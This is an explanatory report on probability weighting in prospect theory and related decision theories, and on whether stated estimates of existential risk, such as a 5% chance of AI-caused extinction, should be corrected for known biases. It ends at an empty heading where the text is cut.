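# Probability weighting and estimates of existential risk

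## What a stated risk is and what probability weighting is

Probability weighting is a pattern in how people choose under risk. When people face a small chance of a very large gain or loss, they tend to act as if that chance were bigger than it is. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky made the pattern part of prospect theory, their 1979 account of how people decide between gambles, and economists have since used it to explain behaviour in insurance, betting and share markets. Estimates of existential risk, by contrast, come from asking experts, practised forecasters or members of the public how likely it is that humanity will die out, or suffer some permanent ruin, by a given date.

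If someone reports a 5% chance that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause human extinction, a reader who has heard that people mishandle small probabilities may want to lower the figure, perhaps to 2% or 0.1%. Whether that is reasonable depends on what the 5% measures and on which mistake psychologists have found.

### Extinction, existential risk and catastrophe

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he listed three such outcomes besides extinction: humanity survives but stagnates permanently, it reaches advanced technology in a form that is flawed beyond repair, or it reaches a good position and later ruins it. So a person can put existential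 risk from AI at 10% and extinction from AI at 2% without contradiction.

An estimate of extinction risk also needs a date, and "a 5% chance of extinction" is close to meaningless without one. Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that no species can outlast the heat death of the universe, so humanity's extinction is certain eventually, and the concern is that it will happen early.

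"Catastrophe" is an even looser term. *Extinction of the human species* gives two thresholds from the literature on global catastrophes: 10 million deaths (or 10 trillion dollars of damage), and 10% of the world's population, which is about eighty times as many deaths. In this report, it means the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years, as defined in the Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 with subject experts and skilled generalist forecasters. The organisers defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive.

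A stated risk depends heavily on which outcome it refers to. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction, while the median skilled forecaster gave 9% and 1%. A reader who confuses the two outcomes is off by a factor of more than three for the experts and nine for the forecasters, even without any psychological distortion.

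### The probability of something that happens once

Bostrom takes the relevant sense of probability to be, roughly, the credence (degree of belief) that an ideally reasonable observer should assign on the evidence now available. The 5% cannot be a frequency, as the chance of a house fire is, because nobody can count how often humanity goes extinct. In Bostrom's example, an empty cave is still unsafe, for the purpose of deciding whether to go in, if you cannot tell whether a hungry lion lives there.

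Before the first atomic bomb test, there was some concern that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk at the time, because the people deciding had to act on what they knew. By that standard, 5% can be a good estimate of a risk in 2026 even if someone who knew all the facts would put it at 0% or 100%.

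Economists often determine a subjective probability by asking what bets a person would accept, but this method fails for existential risk. Bostrom allows that betting odds may illustrate the idea but rejects them as a definition, since a person who bets on human extinction could never collect. In most cases, readers have only the probability people state when asked, without the money at stake that usually gives people a reason to answer carefully.

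An estimate of risk ought to include the chance that the reasoning behind it is wrong. Suppose a calculation puts the chance of some disaster at 1 in 1,000,000, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the calculation is seriously flawed, in which case the disaster has a 1% chance. (The figures are invented; Bostrom makes the argument in general terms.) The flawed case contributes 0.001 × 0.01, or 10 in a million, and the sound case contributes about 1 in a million. The total is about 11 in a million, eleven times the calculated risk, and nearly all of it comes from doubt about the calculation. This bears on whether to cut a high estimate, because someone who reports a higher risk than the best available model gives may be making this adjustment rather than an error.

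The main test of ordinary forecasts is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 5% chance, about one in twenty of them happens. Superforecasters are people whom researchers selected for their accuracy in earlier tournaments, on questions that resolved within a few years at most. Testing calibration and selecting superforecasters both require resolved questions, and there are none on extinction. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, their journal article on the tournament, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) acknowledge limits on what even skilled forecasters can achieve with rare or unprecedented events. Someone who calls a reported extinction risk "too high" is claiming that it exceeds what the evidence warrants. That claim may well be true, but a reader has to support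 it indirectly, from how the same people or methods perform on questions with known answers.

### Belief, report and decision weight

Suppose a traveller thinks there is about a 1 in 200 chance that an airline will lose her suitcase. On a customer survey that accepts only whole percentages, she puts the chance at 1%, the lowest option above zero. The airline offers to insure the suitcase's contents, worth $500, for $15, and she buys the cover. If she cared only about average costs, the cover would be worth buying only if the chance of loss were at least 3%, because $15 is 3% of $500.

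She believes the chance is 0.5%, reports it as 1%, and chooses as if it were at least 3%. The last figure is a decision weight, which is the influence a probability has on a choice, inferred from the choice. Inferring it requires assuming how much she minds losing $500. If the loss would spoil an important trip, she might buy the cover without distorting the probability.

If the airline loses 1 suitcase in 200, her belief is accurate, but the form doubled the figure she reported, and she probably overweighted the risk at the desk. If it loses 1 in 1,000, she also overestimated the risk by a factor of five. A person can overestimate a risk without overweighting it, or overweight it without overestimating it. Overestimation means believing or reporting a probability larger than the true one, while overweighting means choosing as if a known probability were larger than it is.

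In his review *The Psychology of Tail Events*, the finance economist Barberis gives the example of an event whose true probability is 0.001. A person who does not know this may judge the probability to be 0.002, and may then give the event a weight of more than 0.002 in her decision. The increase from 0.001 to 0.002 reflects her beliefs, and any further increase reflects her preferences. Barberis does not separate what a person believes from what she reports, but the distinction is worth making for extinction, because changing how researchers word the question can shift the public's answers by orders of magnitude, and people's beliefs are unlikely to shift that much.

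### Why overweighting does not show that a report is too high

Prospect theory is about the traveller's choice at the desk and does not directly address her entry on the form, because it was developed to explain how people choose between gambles. Barberis notes that people typically prefer a 0.001 chance of winning $5,000 to a certain $5, but would rather pay $5 than face a 0.001 chance of losing $5,000. The first gamble wins $5 on average and the second loses $5 on average, so the same people seek risk in one case and avoid it in the other. Expected utility theory, the standard model in which people weight the value of each outcome by its actual probability, has difficulty explaining this. Giving the 0.001 chance extra weight explains both preferences, since it makes the prize more attractive and the loss more frightening.

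In experiments of this kind, the researchers state the probability of 0.001, so participants do not have to estimate it and cannot get it wrong. Barberis calls it a common misconception that probability weighting is about overestimating small probabilities. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues write in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* that prospect theory does not assume its decision weights match any probability judgment a person could give on request. Researchers infer the weights from choices, and people choose *as if* rare events counted for more.

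The person who reports 5% might overweight that risk and decide where to work or give money as if the chance were 10%. Her belief and her report would both still be 5%. Cutting the reported figure to 2.5% would misrepresent what she thinks and leave her decisions unchanged. Anyone who wants to correct for overweighting has to adjust the decision itself, and it is not obvious that they should. Barberis treats overestimation as a mistake and overweighting as less clearly one. Someone who knows the exact odds and still pays extra to avoid ruin may simply care a great deal about avoiding it.

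Even specialists can make this mistake. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (Morris, 2023), a post written with the Forecasting Research Institute about its tournament, cites Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper for the claim that estimates of tiny probabilities are unstable, in that people mostly ignore very unlikely events but overweight them once asked to think about them. The worry about estimates may be justified, and the post proposes to test it. But the 1979 paper supports it only weakly, because that paper is about choices between gambles with stated odds.

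None of this shows that the 5% is free of bias. Barberis summarises separate evidence on beliefs as showing that people tend to overestimate the probability of rare, high-impact events, though he warns that this summary glosses over many subtleties. He also gives a prominent exception, which is that before the 2008 financial crisis most people appeared to think a meltdown that severe was highly improbable. He suggests that both patterns arise because people judge how likely an event is by how easily they can recall instances of it. Plane crashes get heavy news coverage and come to mind at once, whereas few people in 2006 could recall similar economic conditions ending in a collapse.

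It is unclear whether this makes people overestimate or underestimate the risk of extinction. Films and headlines supply vivid images of extinction, but nobody remembers a case, and Bostrom suspected that this lack of experience would make such risks hard to take seriously. Studies of judgment are needed to show the direction of the error, if there is one.

Hertwig and colleagues found that when people learn the odds by sampling outcomes, they choose as if they *under*weight rare events. Other work appeared to show that people overestimate the same events when asked about them, which seemed to conflict with their choices. Szollosi, Liang and Konstantinidis (2019) re-examined this puzzle in *Simultaneous Underweighting and Overestimation of Rare Events* and found that people's beliefs were consistent with their decisions, though not necessarily with the environment. If so, choices can carry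 some information about beliefs when people have had to work out the odds for themselves. Gambles with stated odds are different because the experimenter has fixed the belief in advance.

People may also state a risk that differs from what they believe. Someone who believes the risk is 1% might say 5% to get people to listen, or 0.1% to avoid looking foolish in front of colleagues. A reader with evidence of either would be right to adjust the figure, but for reasons unrelated to prospect theory.

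### Log-odds

Percentages are a poor scale for measuring the size of an adjustment, because 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 1,000,000 look the same on a chart that runs from 0% to 100%. Log-odds separate them. For a probability p, the odds are p/(1−p) and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. An even chance has log-odds of zero, and less likely events have negative log-odds.

| Probability | Odds against | Log-odds |
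|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 to 1 | −2.94 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 999 to 1 | −6.91 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 999,999 to 1 | −13.82 |

A drop in probability from 5% to 1 in 1,000 is 4.9 percentage points, and a further drop to 1 in 1,000,000 is about 0.1. In log-odds, the first drop is 3.96 and the second is 6.91, so the second is larger. At low probabilities, every tenfold change in the probability changes the log-odds by about 2.3.

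The log-odds scale also matches the way evidence works. By Bayes' rule, evidence that is ten times as likely if a claim is true as if it is false multiplies the odds by ten, which adds 2.3 to the log-odds wherever a person starts. It moves someone at 5% to about 34%, and someone at 0.1% to about 1%. Both have responded equally to the evidence, even though the second person's probability rose by less than one percentage point.

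Halving a 5% estimate shifts it by only 0.72 on this log-odds scale. Morris worries about whether forecasters can tell 0.001% from 0.000001%. Those two figures are 6.9 apart on the scale, though they differ by less than a thousandth of a percentage point.

Log-odds also show how wide a range the phrase "small probability" covers. Hertwig and colleagues counted anything up to 20% as rare, a cut-off they called somewhat arbitrary. The rarest outcome in their gambles had a probability of 2.5%, or −3.66 in log-odds. A stated risk of 5% falls between those two values. A forecast of 1 in 1,000,000 is about ten log-odds units below 2.5%, and choices over a 2.5% chance offer little guidance on how people treat a probability that small.

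## The mathematics of weighting very small probabilities

A weighting function is a formula that turns a probability into a decision weight. Once researchers have fitted one to people's choices between gambles, anyone can use it to calculate a weight for a probability of 1 in 1,000,000, even if the participants never faced odds that long. Whether that weight is meaningful depends on how the researchers arrived at the formula and which probabilities they tested.

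### Expected utility and the 1979 change

Under expected utility theory, a person values a gamble by multiplying the utility of each outcome by its probability and adding up the results:

U = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

Here u(x) is how much the person values ending up with x, which in most economic applications is her total wealth. The shape of u alone determines how cautious she is. If the step from $0 to $50,000 matters more to her than the step from $50,000 to $100,000, she will prefer a certain $50,000 to an even chance of $100,000 or nothing. Each utility is multiplied by its unaltered probability, so taking one percentage point off the chance of a disaster adds the same expected utility whether the chance falls from 1% to zero or from 51% to 50%.

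Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect Theory*, give an example from Zeckhauser that makes it hard to believe people weight probabilities linearly. Someone forced to play Russian roulette can pay to remove one bullet from the gun. Most people feel they would pay much more to go from one bullet to none than from four to three, although both reduce the probability of death by the same amount, 1/6. If anything, the player with four bullets should pay more, because money is worth less to someone who is less likely to live to spend it.

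Kahneman and Tversky replaced both u and the probabilities. For a gamble with a chance p of outcome x, a chance q of outcome y and otherwise nothing, their equation is

V = π(p)v(x) + π(q)v(y)

The function v assigns values to gains and losses relative to the person's current position. It flattens as the amounts grow, and it is steeper for losses than for gains. The function π converts probabilities into decision weights, with π(0) = 0 and π(1) = 1. Unlike probabilities, the weights for an event happening and not happening typically add up to less than 1.

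The preference for paying $5 over facing a 0.001 chance of losing $5,000 shows how to infer a probability's weight from a choice. Someone with that preference finds losing $5 less than π(0.001) times as bad as losing $5,000, where π(0.001) is the weight she gives to a probability of 0.001. Because the value function v flattens as losses grow, she finds losing $5,000 at most 1,000 times as bad as losing $5. Therefore, π(0.001) must be greater than 0.001.

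The inference fails if v does not flatten, just as the traveller might have insured her suitcase because the trip was important and not because she overweighted the risk. There is no agreed measure of how much worse extinction is than an ordinary loss, so a decision weight cannot be inferred from a choice about extinction.

### Weights for ranked outcomes

The 1979 equation can rank the better of two gambles lower when a gamble contains two outcomes of nearly the same size. Suppose a 1% chance carries a weight of 4.0% and a 2% chance a weight of 6.2%, as on the curve the same two psychologists later fitted to losses. One gamble has a 2% chance of losing $100. Another splits that risk into a 1% chance of losing $100 and a separate 1% chance of losing $99. The split gamble is better because it never costs more and may cost a dollar less. But the equation gives its two losses a combined weight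 of 7.9%, against 6.2% for the single loss, and so ranks the split gamble lower.

One option dominates another if it is better in some cases and worse in none, and many economists will not accept a theory in which people choose dominated options. To avoid this, Kahneman and Tversky assumed that people spot and reject dominated options before weighing anything. They conceded that a person could still prefer A to B and B to C even though C dominates A.

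Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, removed the problem with an idea that they credit to Quiggin, who proposed it in 1982 for gambles with known odds. Instead of weighting each outcome's probability separately, they rank the outcomes and weight the cumulative probabilities. For losses, with the worst listed first, the rule is:

weight of the worst loss = w(p₁)

weight of the next worst = w(p₁ + p₂) − w(p₁)

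Each loss gets the weight for the probability of doing at least that badly, minus the weight for the probability of doing worse. For gains, the ranking starts from the best outcome. In the split gamble above, the $100 loss now gets 4.0%, the $99 loss gets only the rest of the 6.2%, and the gamble comes out slightly better, as it should.

Tversky and Kahneman illustrate the rule with one roll of a die, in which the player wins the number rolled in dollars if it is even and loses that amount if it is odd. The three possible losses are equally likely, but their weights differ. The table uses the 1992 curve for losses.

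| Outcome | Probability | Decision weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lose $5 | 16.7% | 23.1% |
| Lose $3 | 16.7% | 11.9% |
| Lose $1 | 16.7% | 10.5% |

The 1979 version gave extra weight to any sufficiently unlikely outcome, while the cumulative version gives it to outcomes that are both unlikely and at the end of the ranking, where most people would put extinction. Suppose someone accepts the median expert answers from the 2022 tournament, a 20% chance of catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction. On the same curve, extinction gets a weight of 12.5%, about double its probability. The other 14 percentage points, for a catastrophe that leaves more than a few thousand survivors, get a weight of 13.2%, so nearly all the distortion falls on extinction.

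### The 1992 formula

Tversky and Kahneman used this weighting function:

w(p) = p^g / (p^g + (1 − p)^g)^(1/g)

When the parameter g is 1, the weight equals the probability p. When g is below 1, the weight is higher than p at low probabilities and lower than p at high ones. Tversky and Kahneman (1992) estimated g separately for each of 25 graduate students and found medians of 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses.

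If one person believes the risk of extinction is 3% and another believes it is 0.38%, their estimates differ by a factor of about eight. With g = 0.69, their decision weights are about 8.1% and 2.1%, which differ by a factor of about four. The formula implies that they will act more alike than their beliefs would suggest, because it multiplies the lower estimate by more than five and the higher one by less than three.

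When p is small, the denominator of w(p) is close to 1, so w(p) is roughly p^0.69. Weighting therefore narrows an eightfold ratio between two small probabilities to about 8^0.69, or 4.2.

### Prelec's formula

Prelec (1998), in *The Probability Weighting Function*, derived a different formula from a rule about preferences:

w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^a), with a between 0 and 1

The quantity −ln p is zero when an event is certain and grows as the event becomes less likely. Raising it to a power a below 1 shrinks the large values most, and taking exp of the negative of the result gives a number between 0 and 1. For p = 3% and a = 0.65, −ln p is 3.51, 3.51^0.65 is 2.26, and exp(−2.26) is about 10.4%.

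Prelec calls his rule compound invariance. He imagines someone who is indifferent between $10,000 for certain and a 1/2 chance of $30,000, and also between a 1/2 chance of $10,000 and a 1/6 chance of $30,000. (An expected-utility maximiser with the first preference would need a 1/4 chance of $30,000 in the second case.) Suppose she must now win twice in a row, so that 1/2 becomes 1/4 and 1/6 becomes 1/36, and the $10,000 is replaced with a sum that she values, if certain, the same as a 1/4 chance of $30,000. The rule implies that she is also indifferent between a 1/4 chance of that sum and a 1/36 chance of $30,000. Together with some more technical conditions, the rule allows only the formula above, in which a is the one free parameter. For every value of a, the curve crosses the line w = p at 1/e, or about 37%.

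The value 0.65 has a weaker basis than the 1992 parameters because Prelec did not estimate it from an experiment of his own. He drew his curve at that value beside several curves that other researchers had estimated from choices, and he described the functions in the figure as remarkably close.

The curves do look alike on an ordinary chart, but they separate at low probabilities:

| Probability | 1992 formula, g = 0.69 | Prelec's formula, a = 0.65 | Prelec's weight ÷ 1992 weight |
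|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11.1% | 13.0% | 1.2 |
| 3% | 8.1% | 10.4% | 1.3 |
| 1% | 4.0% | 6.7% | 1.7 |
| 0.38% | 2.1% | 4.7% | 2.3 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.84% | 3.0% | 3.5 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0072% | 0.40% | 56 |

At 1 in 1,000,000, the 1992 formula multiplies the probability by about 72, and Prelec's multiplies it by about 4,000. These figures are not quite comparable, because the first uses the 1992 parameter for losses, 0.69, while Prelec used one curve for both gains and losses. With the 1992 parameter for gains, 0.61, the weight rises to 0.022%, but Prelec's weight is still about eighteen times as large.

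The gap arises because the two formulas approach zero differently. At low probabilities, every tenfold fall in the probability divides the 1992 weight by about 4.9. In Prelec's formula, the divisor keeps shrinking as the probability falls, and between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000,000 it is less than 2. Prelec wanted this feature to capture the feeling that two chances in a million are no different from one. Kahneman and Tversky had similarly proposed in 1979 that a given ratio between two chances matters less when both are small, and Prelec notes that the 1992 formula lacks this property at low probabilities. That is a reason to prefer the shape of his curve, but it does not establish that a one-in-a-million risk has a weight of 0.40%.

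### Beyond the tested probabilities

The lowest probability in Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 experiment was 1%, and they claimed a reasonably good fit for their formula only between 5% and 95%. On the log-odds scale, 1% is as far from 1 in 1,000,000 as it is from 99%, a distance of 9.2 in each case. Using the formula at one in a million therefore means extrapolating below the tested range by the full width of that range.

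The data were already inconsistent at 1%, the edge of that range. The median student treated a 1% chance of losing $200 as equivalent to a certain loss of $3, and a 1% chance of losing $400 as equivalent to one of $14. If v is a power function with Tversky and Kahneman's estimated exponent of 0.88, these answers imply weights of about 2.5% and 5.2%. The formula gives 4.0% for both. Some of the discrepancy may be noise in a sample of 25, but a twofold disagreement at 1% is a poor basis for extrapolating to probabilities four orders of magnitude lower.

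*Curvature of the Probability Weighting Function* (Wu and Gonzalez, 1996) fitted both formulas to a single set of laboratory choices and found a curve that bends one way up to about 40% and the other way above it. This supports the general shape that the formulas share, but more data of the same kind would not settle which formula to use. To tell them apart at one in a million, researchers would need choices over chances of that size and confidence that participants had understood the number.

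In 1979, Kahneman and Tversky wrote that people have a limited ability to comprehend and evaluate extreme probabilities, so "highly unlikely events are either ignored or overweighted". They suggested that people simplify a gamble before judging it and may discard a remote outcome at that stage. If people keep the outcome, there may be a limit to how small a weight they can give it. For this reason, the weighting curve in the 1979 paper stops just before each end. Kahneman and Tversky repeated the warning in 1992, writing that very small probabilities can be "either greatly overweighted or neglected altogether".

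Neither formula can represent this, since both fall smoothly to zero and give every possible event some weight. Suppose half of a group ignore a one-in-a-million risk and the other half weight it at 0.4%. A curve fitted to the group's average would give a weight of 0.2%, which nobody in the group uses. Predicting how a particular person will act requires knowing whether she has discarded the risk, which can't be inferred from the probability alone.

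The endpoint problem can also affect a figure as ordinary as 3%. A reader who mistakes a reported 3% for a decision weight and inverts the formulas to recover the underlying belief gets about 0.66% from the 1992 formula and 0.10% from Prelec's. The two formulas give nearly the same weight to a probability of 3%, but inverting them from a weight of 3% yields probabilities below 1%, where little constrains either curve. Even if it made sense to correct a report in this way, the size of the correction would depend mostly on the choice of formula.

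### Whether unequal weighting is an error

Kahneman and Tversky meant the weights to describe how people choose, not how they should. They wrote in 1979 that such departures from expected utility must lead to "normatively unacceptable consequences", including choices of dominated options, and that people normally correct these when they notice them. But cumulative prospect theory no longer produces dominated choices, so that objection is now much weaker. The remaining dispute is whether an outcome that two options share should be able to affect the choice between them.

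The economist Maurice Allais devised a choice problem that Ahmed, in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*, presents as a draw of one number from 1 to 100. With the usual prizes, a safe option pays $1 million whatever the number. A risky option pays nothing on 1, $5 million on 2 to 11, and $1 million on 12 to 100. Most people take the safe option. If both options instead pay nothing on 12 to 100, most people switch to the risky one.

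Expected utility theory rules out this combination. The numbers from 12 to 100 contribute equally to both options, so they cancel out. If the utility of nothing is 0 and that of $1 million is 1, preferring the safe option requires 0.11 to be greater than 0.10 × u($5 million), and preferring the risky one requires it to be smaller. A defender of the theory can add that anyone who learns that the number is 11 or lower faces the same decision in both versions. Someone who chose differently in the two versions would then have to abandon one of her plans or explain why prizes she can no longer win still matter.

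The philosopher Lara Buchak thinks the switch can be rational. In the first version, the safe option guarantees $1 million, while in the second neither option guarantees anything, so the shared payment does change something that a cautious person might care about. Buchak (2012), in *Risk and Tradeoffs*, objects that expected utility theory does not let people care about "global" properties of a gamble, such as its minimum. In her alternative, risk-weighted expected utility, a person ranks the outcomes from worst to best and maximises

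REU = Σ r(Pᵢ)(u(xᵢ) − u(xᵢ₋₁))

where Pᵢ is the probability of getting xᵢ or something better. The person starts from the worst outcome, which she is sure to match or beat, and adds each possible improvement after passing its probability through her risk function r. If r(p) = p, this is expected utility. A cautious person has an r that lies below p, such as r(p) = p².

With that r and a utility of 1.5 for $5 million, the safe option scores 1 in the first version of Allais's problem and the risky one 0.985. In the second version, the scores are 0.012 and 0.015. The formula therefore reproduces the switch, which expected utility cannot do with any choice of u.

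The mathematics closely resembles that of the cumulative theory of 1992, but Buchak offers it as an account of how people may rationally choose. She says in *Precis of Risk and Rationality* (2017) that rational decision-making has three components: utilities, probabilities and attitudes to risk.

Expected utility remains the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), which lists risk aversion as one of four major challenges to it. Its defenders reply to Buchak that if ruin is terrible, its utility should already be very low, so giving it extra weight counts the same harm twice. Ahmed also observes that people's actual choices may have no bearing on how they ought to choose. Both points are fair, but the first does not help with Allais's problem, where adjusting the utilities cannot produce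 the switch. The disagreement is about whether, after settling how good and how likely each outcome is, a person still has a choice to make about how much security she wants.

Even if Buchak is right, her argument does not justify weights as large as those in the table of formulas. When r(p) = p² and the only alternatives are extinction and survival, extinction gets a weight of 1 − (1 − p)², which is about 2p when p is small. A 3% risk gets a weight of 5.9%, a 0.38% risk gets 0.76%, and a one-in-a-million risk gets about two in a million. The roughly eightfold gap between the two believers therefore barely changes. A person could adopt a steeper r that multiplies tiny risks by thousands, but she would need a reason to give them that much weight beyond a general wish for security.

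Ignoring a one-in-a-million chance of ruin is harder to defend than giving it double weight. Someone who ignores it would not pay even a cent to remove it, and would be indifferent between two options that are identical except that one might ruin her. This indifference is irrational under expected utility theory, and also under Buchak's theory if the risk function r keeps increasing up to probability 1.

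## Experiments with gambles

### The 1979 problems and their replication

Kahneman and Tversky based their 1979 theory on answers to hypothetical questions. They asked students and university staff to choose between two gambles, or between a gamble and a certain amount. Between 64 and 141 people answered each question. In one problem, 72% preferred a 0.001 chance of winning 5,000 Israeli pounds to a certain 5 pounds. When the same amounts were losses, 83% preferred to lose 5 pounds for certain. The median Israeli household took home about 3,000 pounds a month, well under the 5,000 at stake.

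Other problems kept the prizes fixed and changed the odds. When participants chose between a 45% chance of 6,000 and a 90% chance of 3,000, 86% took the likelier prize. When the chances fell to 0.1% and 0.2%, 73% took the larger prize. The smaller prize is twice as likely as the larger one in both problems, so an expected-utility maximiser would have to make the same choice in both. People apparently treated 0.1% and 0.2% as about equally remote and chose by the size of the prize. Someone who thinks this way might hardly change her behaviour if a forecaster doubled an extinction risk from 0.1% to 0.2%.

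Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues (2020), in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, gave 17 of the 20 original problems to 4,098 people in 19 countries. They scaled the amounts to local incomes and, like Kahneman and Tversky, used imaginary money. When they pooled the countries, they counted 16 of the 17 problems (94%) as replicated. When they tested each country separately, 81% of the results were statistically significant in the original direction. But 77% of the effects were smaller than in 1979, which means people usually split more evenly between the options than the original participants had.

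Both 0.001 problems replicated in the pooled data. However, the switch between them, from taking the gamble on gains to avoiding it on losses, was significant in only 63% of the countries, and it was not significant among the roughly 1,000 participants from a paid online platform. The switch between the 45%/90% problem and the 0.1%/0.2% problem replicated in every country, for both gains and losses. There is therefore stronger evidence that people respond weakly to differences between tiny chances than that they reliably gamble on a 0.001 chance of a gain and insure against a 0.001 chance of a loss.

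An earlier replication by Millroth and colleagues found no significant preference for the 0.001 chance of a prize over the certain 5. Nearly three-quarters of its participants had trouble with numbers. Ruggeri and colleagues suggest that numeracy may explain why its result differed from theirs, although they did not measure numeracy in their own sample. If they are right, the standard result at 1 in 1,000 depends partly on how numerate the participants are.

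The majority pattern also doesn't reliably predict what any one person will do. Millroth and colleagues counted how many pairs of choices each participant made that prospect theory predicts and expected utility theory does not. The most common count was two out of nine, and nobody made all nine. In a similar count by Ruggeri and colleagues, the most common result was five out of 13. Even a reader who wanted to correct someone's *choices* for overweighting could not assume that that person overweights small chances just because most people in an experiment did.

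### When people learn the odds by sampling

In all of these problems, the experimenters stated the odds. Outside the laboratory, people often have to estimate the odds from experience, and Hertwig and colleagues found in 2004 that the pattern reverses when they do. Their participants saw two buttons on a screen that each drew an outcome from a hidden gamble. They could press the buttons as often as they liked without winning or losing anything, and then chose one gamble for a draw that counted. A separate group read descriptions of the same gambles that stated the odds.

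In one problem, people chose between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. Of those who read the odds, 64% chose the certain loss, but only 28% of those who sampled did. When the same amounts were gains, 48% of the readers and 20% of the samplers preferred a 10% chance of winning 32 points to a certain 3. The samplers chose as if the rare outcome hardly mattered, whether it was a gain or a loss.

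Small samples explain much of this gap. Participants typically drew about 15 times in total, or around seven times from each gamble. The chance of never seeing an outcome with probability p in n draws is (1 − p)ⁿ. With seven draws, that is 48% for a 10% outcome and 84% for a 2.5% outcome. Most people therefore never see the 2.5% outcome, but the few who do see it in at least 14% of their draws (one in seven), so the samples are accurate on average.

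Someone with such a sample may think the event is impossible, or much rarer than it is, and choose accordingly. She has underestimated its probability, but an observer who knows the true odds and sees only her choice would say she underweighted it. This fits Szollosi and colleagues' finding that people's beliefs in these tasks are consistent with their decisions.

Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018) pooled more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description–Experience Gap*. They found that sampling error from small samples was the largest cause of the gap between choices made after reading the odds and choices made after sampling outcomes, but a gap remained even when sampling error was practically absent. They also found signs that people weight probabilities differently after sampling than after reading the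 odds, at least in problems that set a risky option against a safe one.

It takes about 3,000 draws to have a 95% chance of seeing a 1-in-1,000 outcome at least once. More draws would not help with human extinction, because nobody alive can have seen it happen, whatever the risk has been. Someone who judges the risk from experience is like a participant whose draws have all been safe, while someone who has read a 5% estimate in a report is more like a participant who was told the odds. The two kinds of experiment therefore suggest opposite errors in how people *act* on extinction risk, and it is hard to say which is the better guide.

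### Outcomes that provoke strong feelings

Most experiments on probability weighting use money. Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001) argued in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* that people pay less attention to the probability when an outcome arouses strong feelings. They asked 40 students to imagine choosing between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. 30% chose the kiss when both were certain, and 65% did when each had a 1% chance.

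In another of their experiments, people said how much they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20 or of getting a painful but harmless electric shock. As the chance rose from 1% to 99%, the median payment rose from $1 to $18 for the loss, but only from $7 to $10 for the shock. If people treat extinction as they treated the shock, they might work nearly as hard to prevent it when the risk is 0.1% as when it is 5%.

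Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018) repeated the kiss experiment with more than 7,000 people in *Many Labs 2*, a large project to replicate psychology experiments, and found a very small difference in the opposite direction. They did not repeat the shock experiment. In *Valuing Money and Things*, McGraw, Shafir and Todorov (2010) offer an explanation for results like the shock prices that does not depend on emotion. People can roughly multiply $20 by 1%, but they cannot do the same with a shock, so they rely less on the probability.

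Extinction is both frightening and hard to price, so either explanation implies that people might respond weakly to its probability. But neither can be used to work out how large the decision weight would be, and the weights researchers have fitted to money gambles are a doubtful substitute.

### Uncertainty about one's own answer

A weighting function describes people's choices but doesn't explain them. One possible explanation is that people are unsure what a gamble is worth to them and settle on a value in the middle. Enke and Graeber, in *Note on When are Decisions Improvable*, define cognitive uncertainty as people's uncertainty about which decision is best before the outcome is known, given whatever preferences they have. For example, a person may be unsure how much she minds risk or how to combine the prizes and the odds into a single value.

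In *Cognitive Uncertainty* (2023), Enke and Graeber had people value gambles and say how sure they were of their valuations. The valuations of people who were less sure changed less as the stated probability changed. These people put relatively high values on unlikely prizes and relatively low values on likely ones, as a weighting function with the usual shape predicts. Making the problems more complicated had a similar effect, which suggests that the uncertainty causes the pattern.

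Enke and Graeber found the same compression towards the middle when people updated their beliefs on new evidence and when they forecast economic variables, which makes their explanation unusually relevant to stated probabilities. If someone who is unsure drifts towards the middle of the scale when she values a gamble, she may do the same when she reports the chance of extinction. If her belief is close to zero, that drift would raise her estimate. Testing this would require asking people about their beliefs rather than about gambles.

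### Gambles with the risk removed

Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, tested whether the pattern appears even without risk. He showed participants sets of 100 imaginary boxes, such as 10 boxes containing $25 each and 90 containing nothing. In the gamble, the computer opened one box at random and paid its contents. In what he calls a deterministic mirror, participants received the total contents of all 100 boxes divided by 100, which is $2.50 in this example. Valuing this mirror at $5 is a mistake that attitudes to risk can't explain, because the $2.50 is certain.

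Participants valued each set of boxes by going down a list of choices between the boxes and a guaranteed amount that rose by $1 per row. The row where they switched to the guaranteed amount gave their valuation. With the gambles, Oprea found what economists call the fourfold pattern, in which people take risks on unlikely gains and likely losses but avoid them on likely gains and unlikely losses. He found the same pattern with the mirrors, about 97% as strong.

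Participants who made larger errors with the mirrors also tended to show a stronger pattern with the gambles (correlation 0.62). If attitudes to risk were the only cause, people should show the pattern with the gambles but not with the mirrors, and only 14% of participants did. Changing how participants stated their valuations had about four times as much effect as removing the risk. Oprea concludes that the pattern comes largely from mistakes people make when something is difficult to value. He thinks governments should not treat such mistakes as preferences when they design policy.

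This bears on whether overweighting is an error. Buchak defends unequal weighting by people who know what each gamble offers and care about security. Her defence does not cover someone who overvalues a guaranteed $2.50 because she has misjudged the boxes' total.

### Whether the participants were confused

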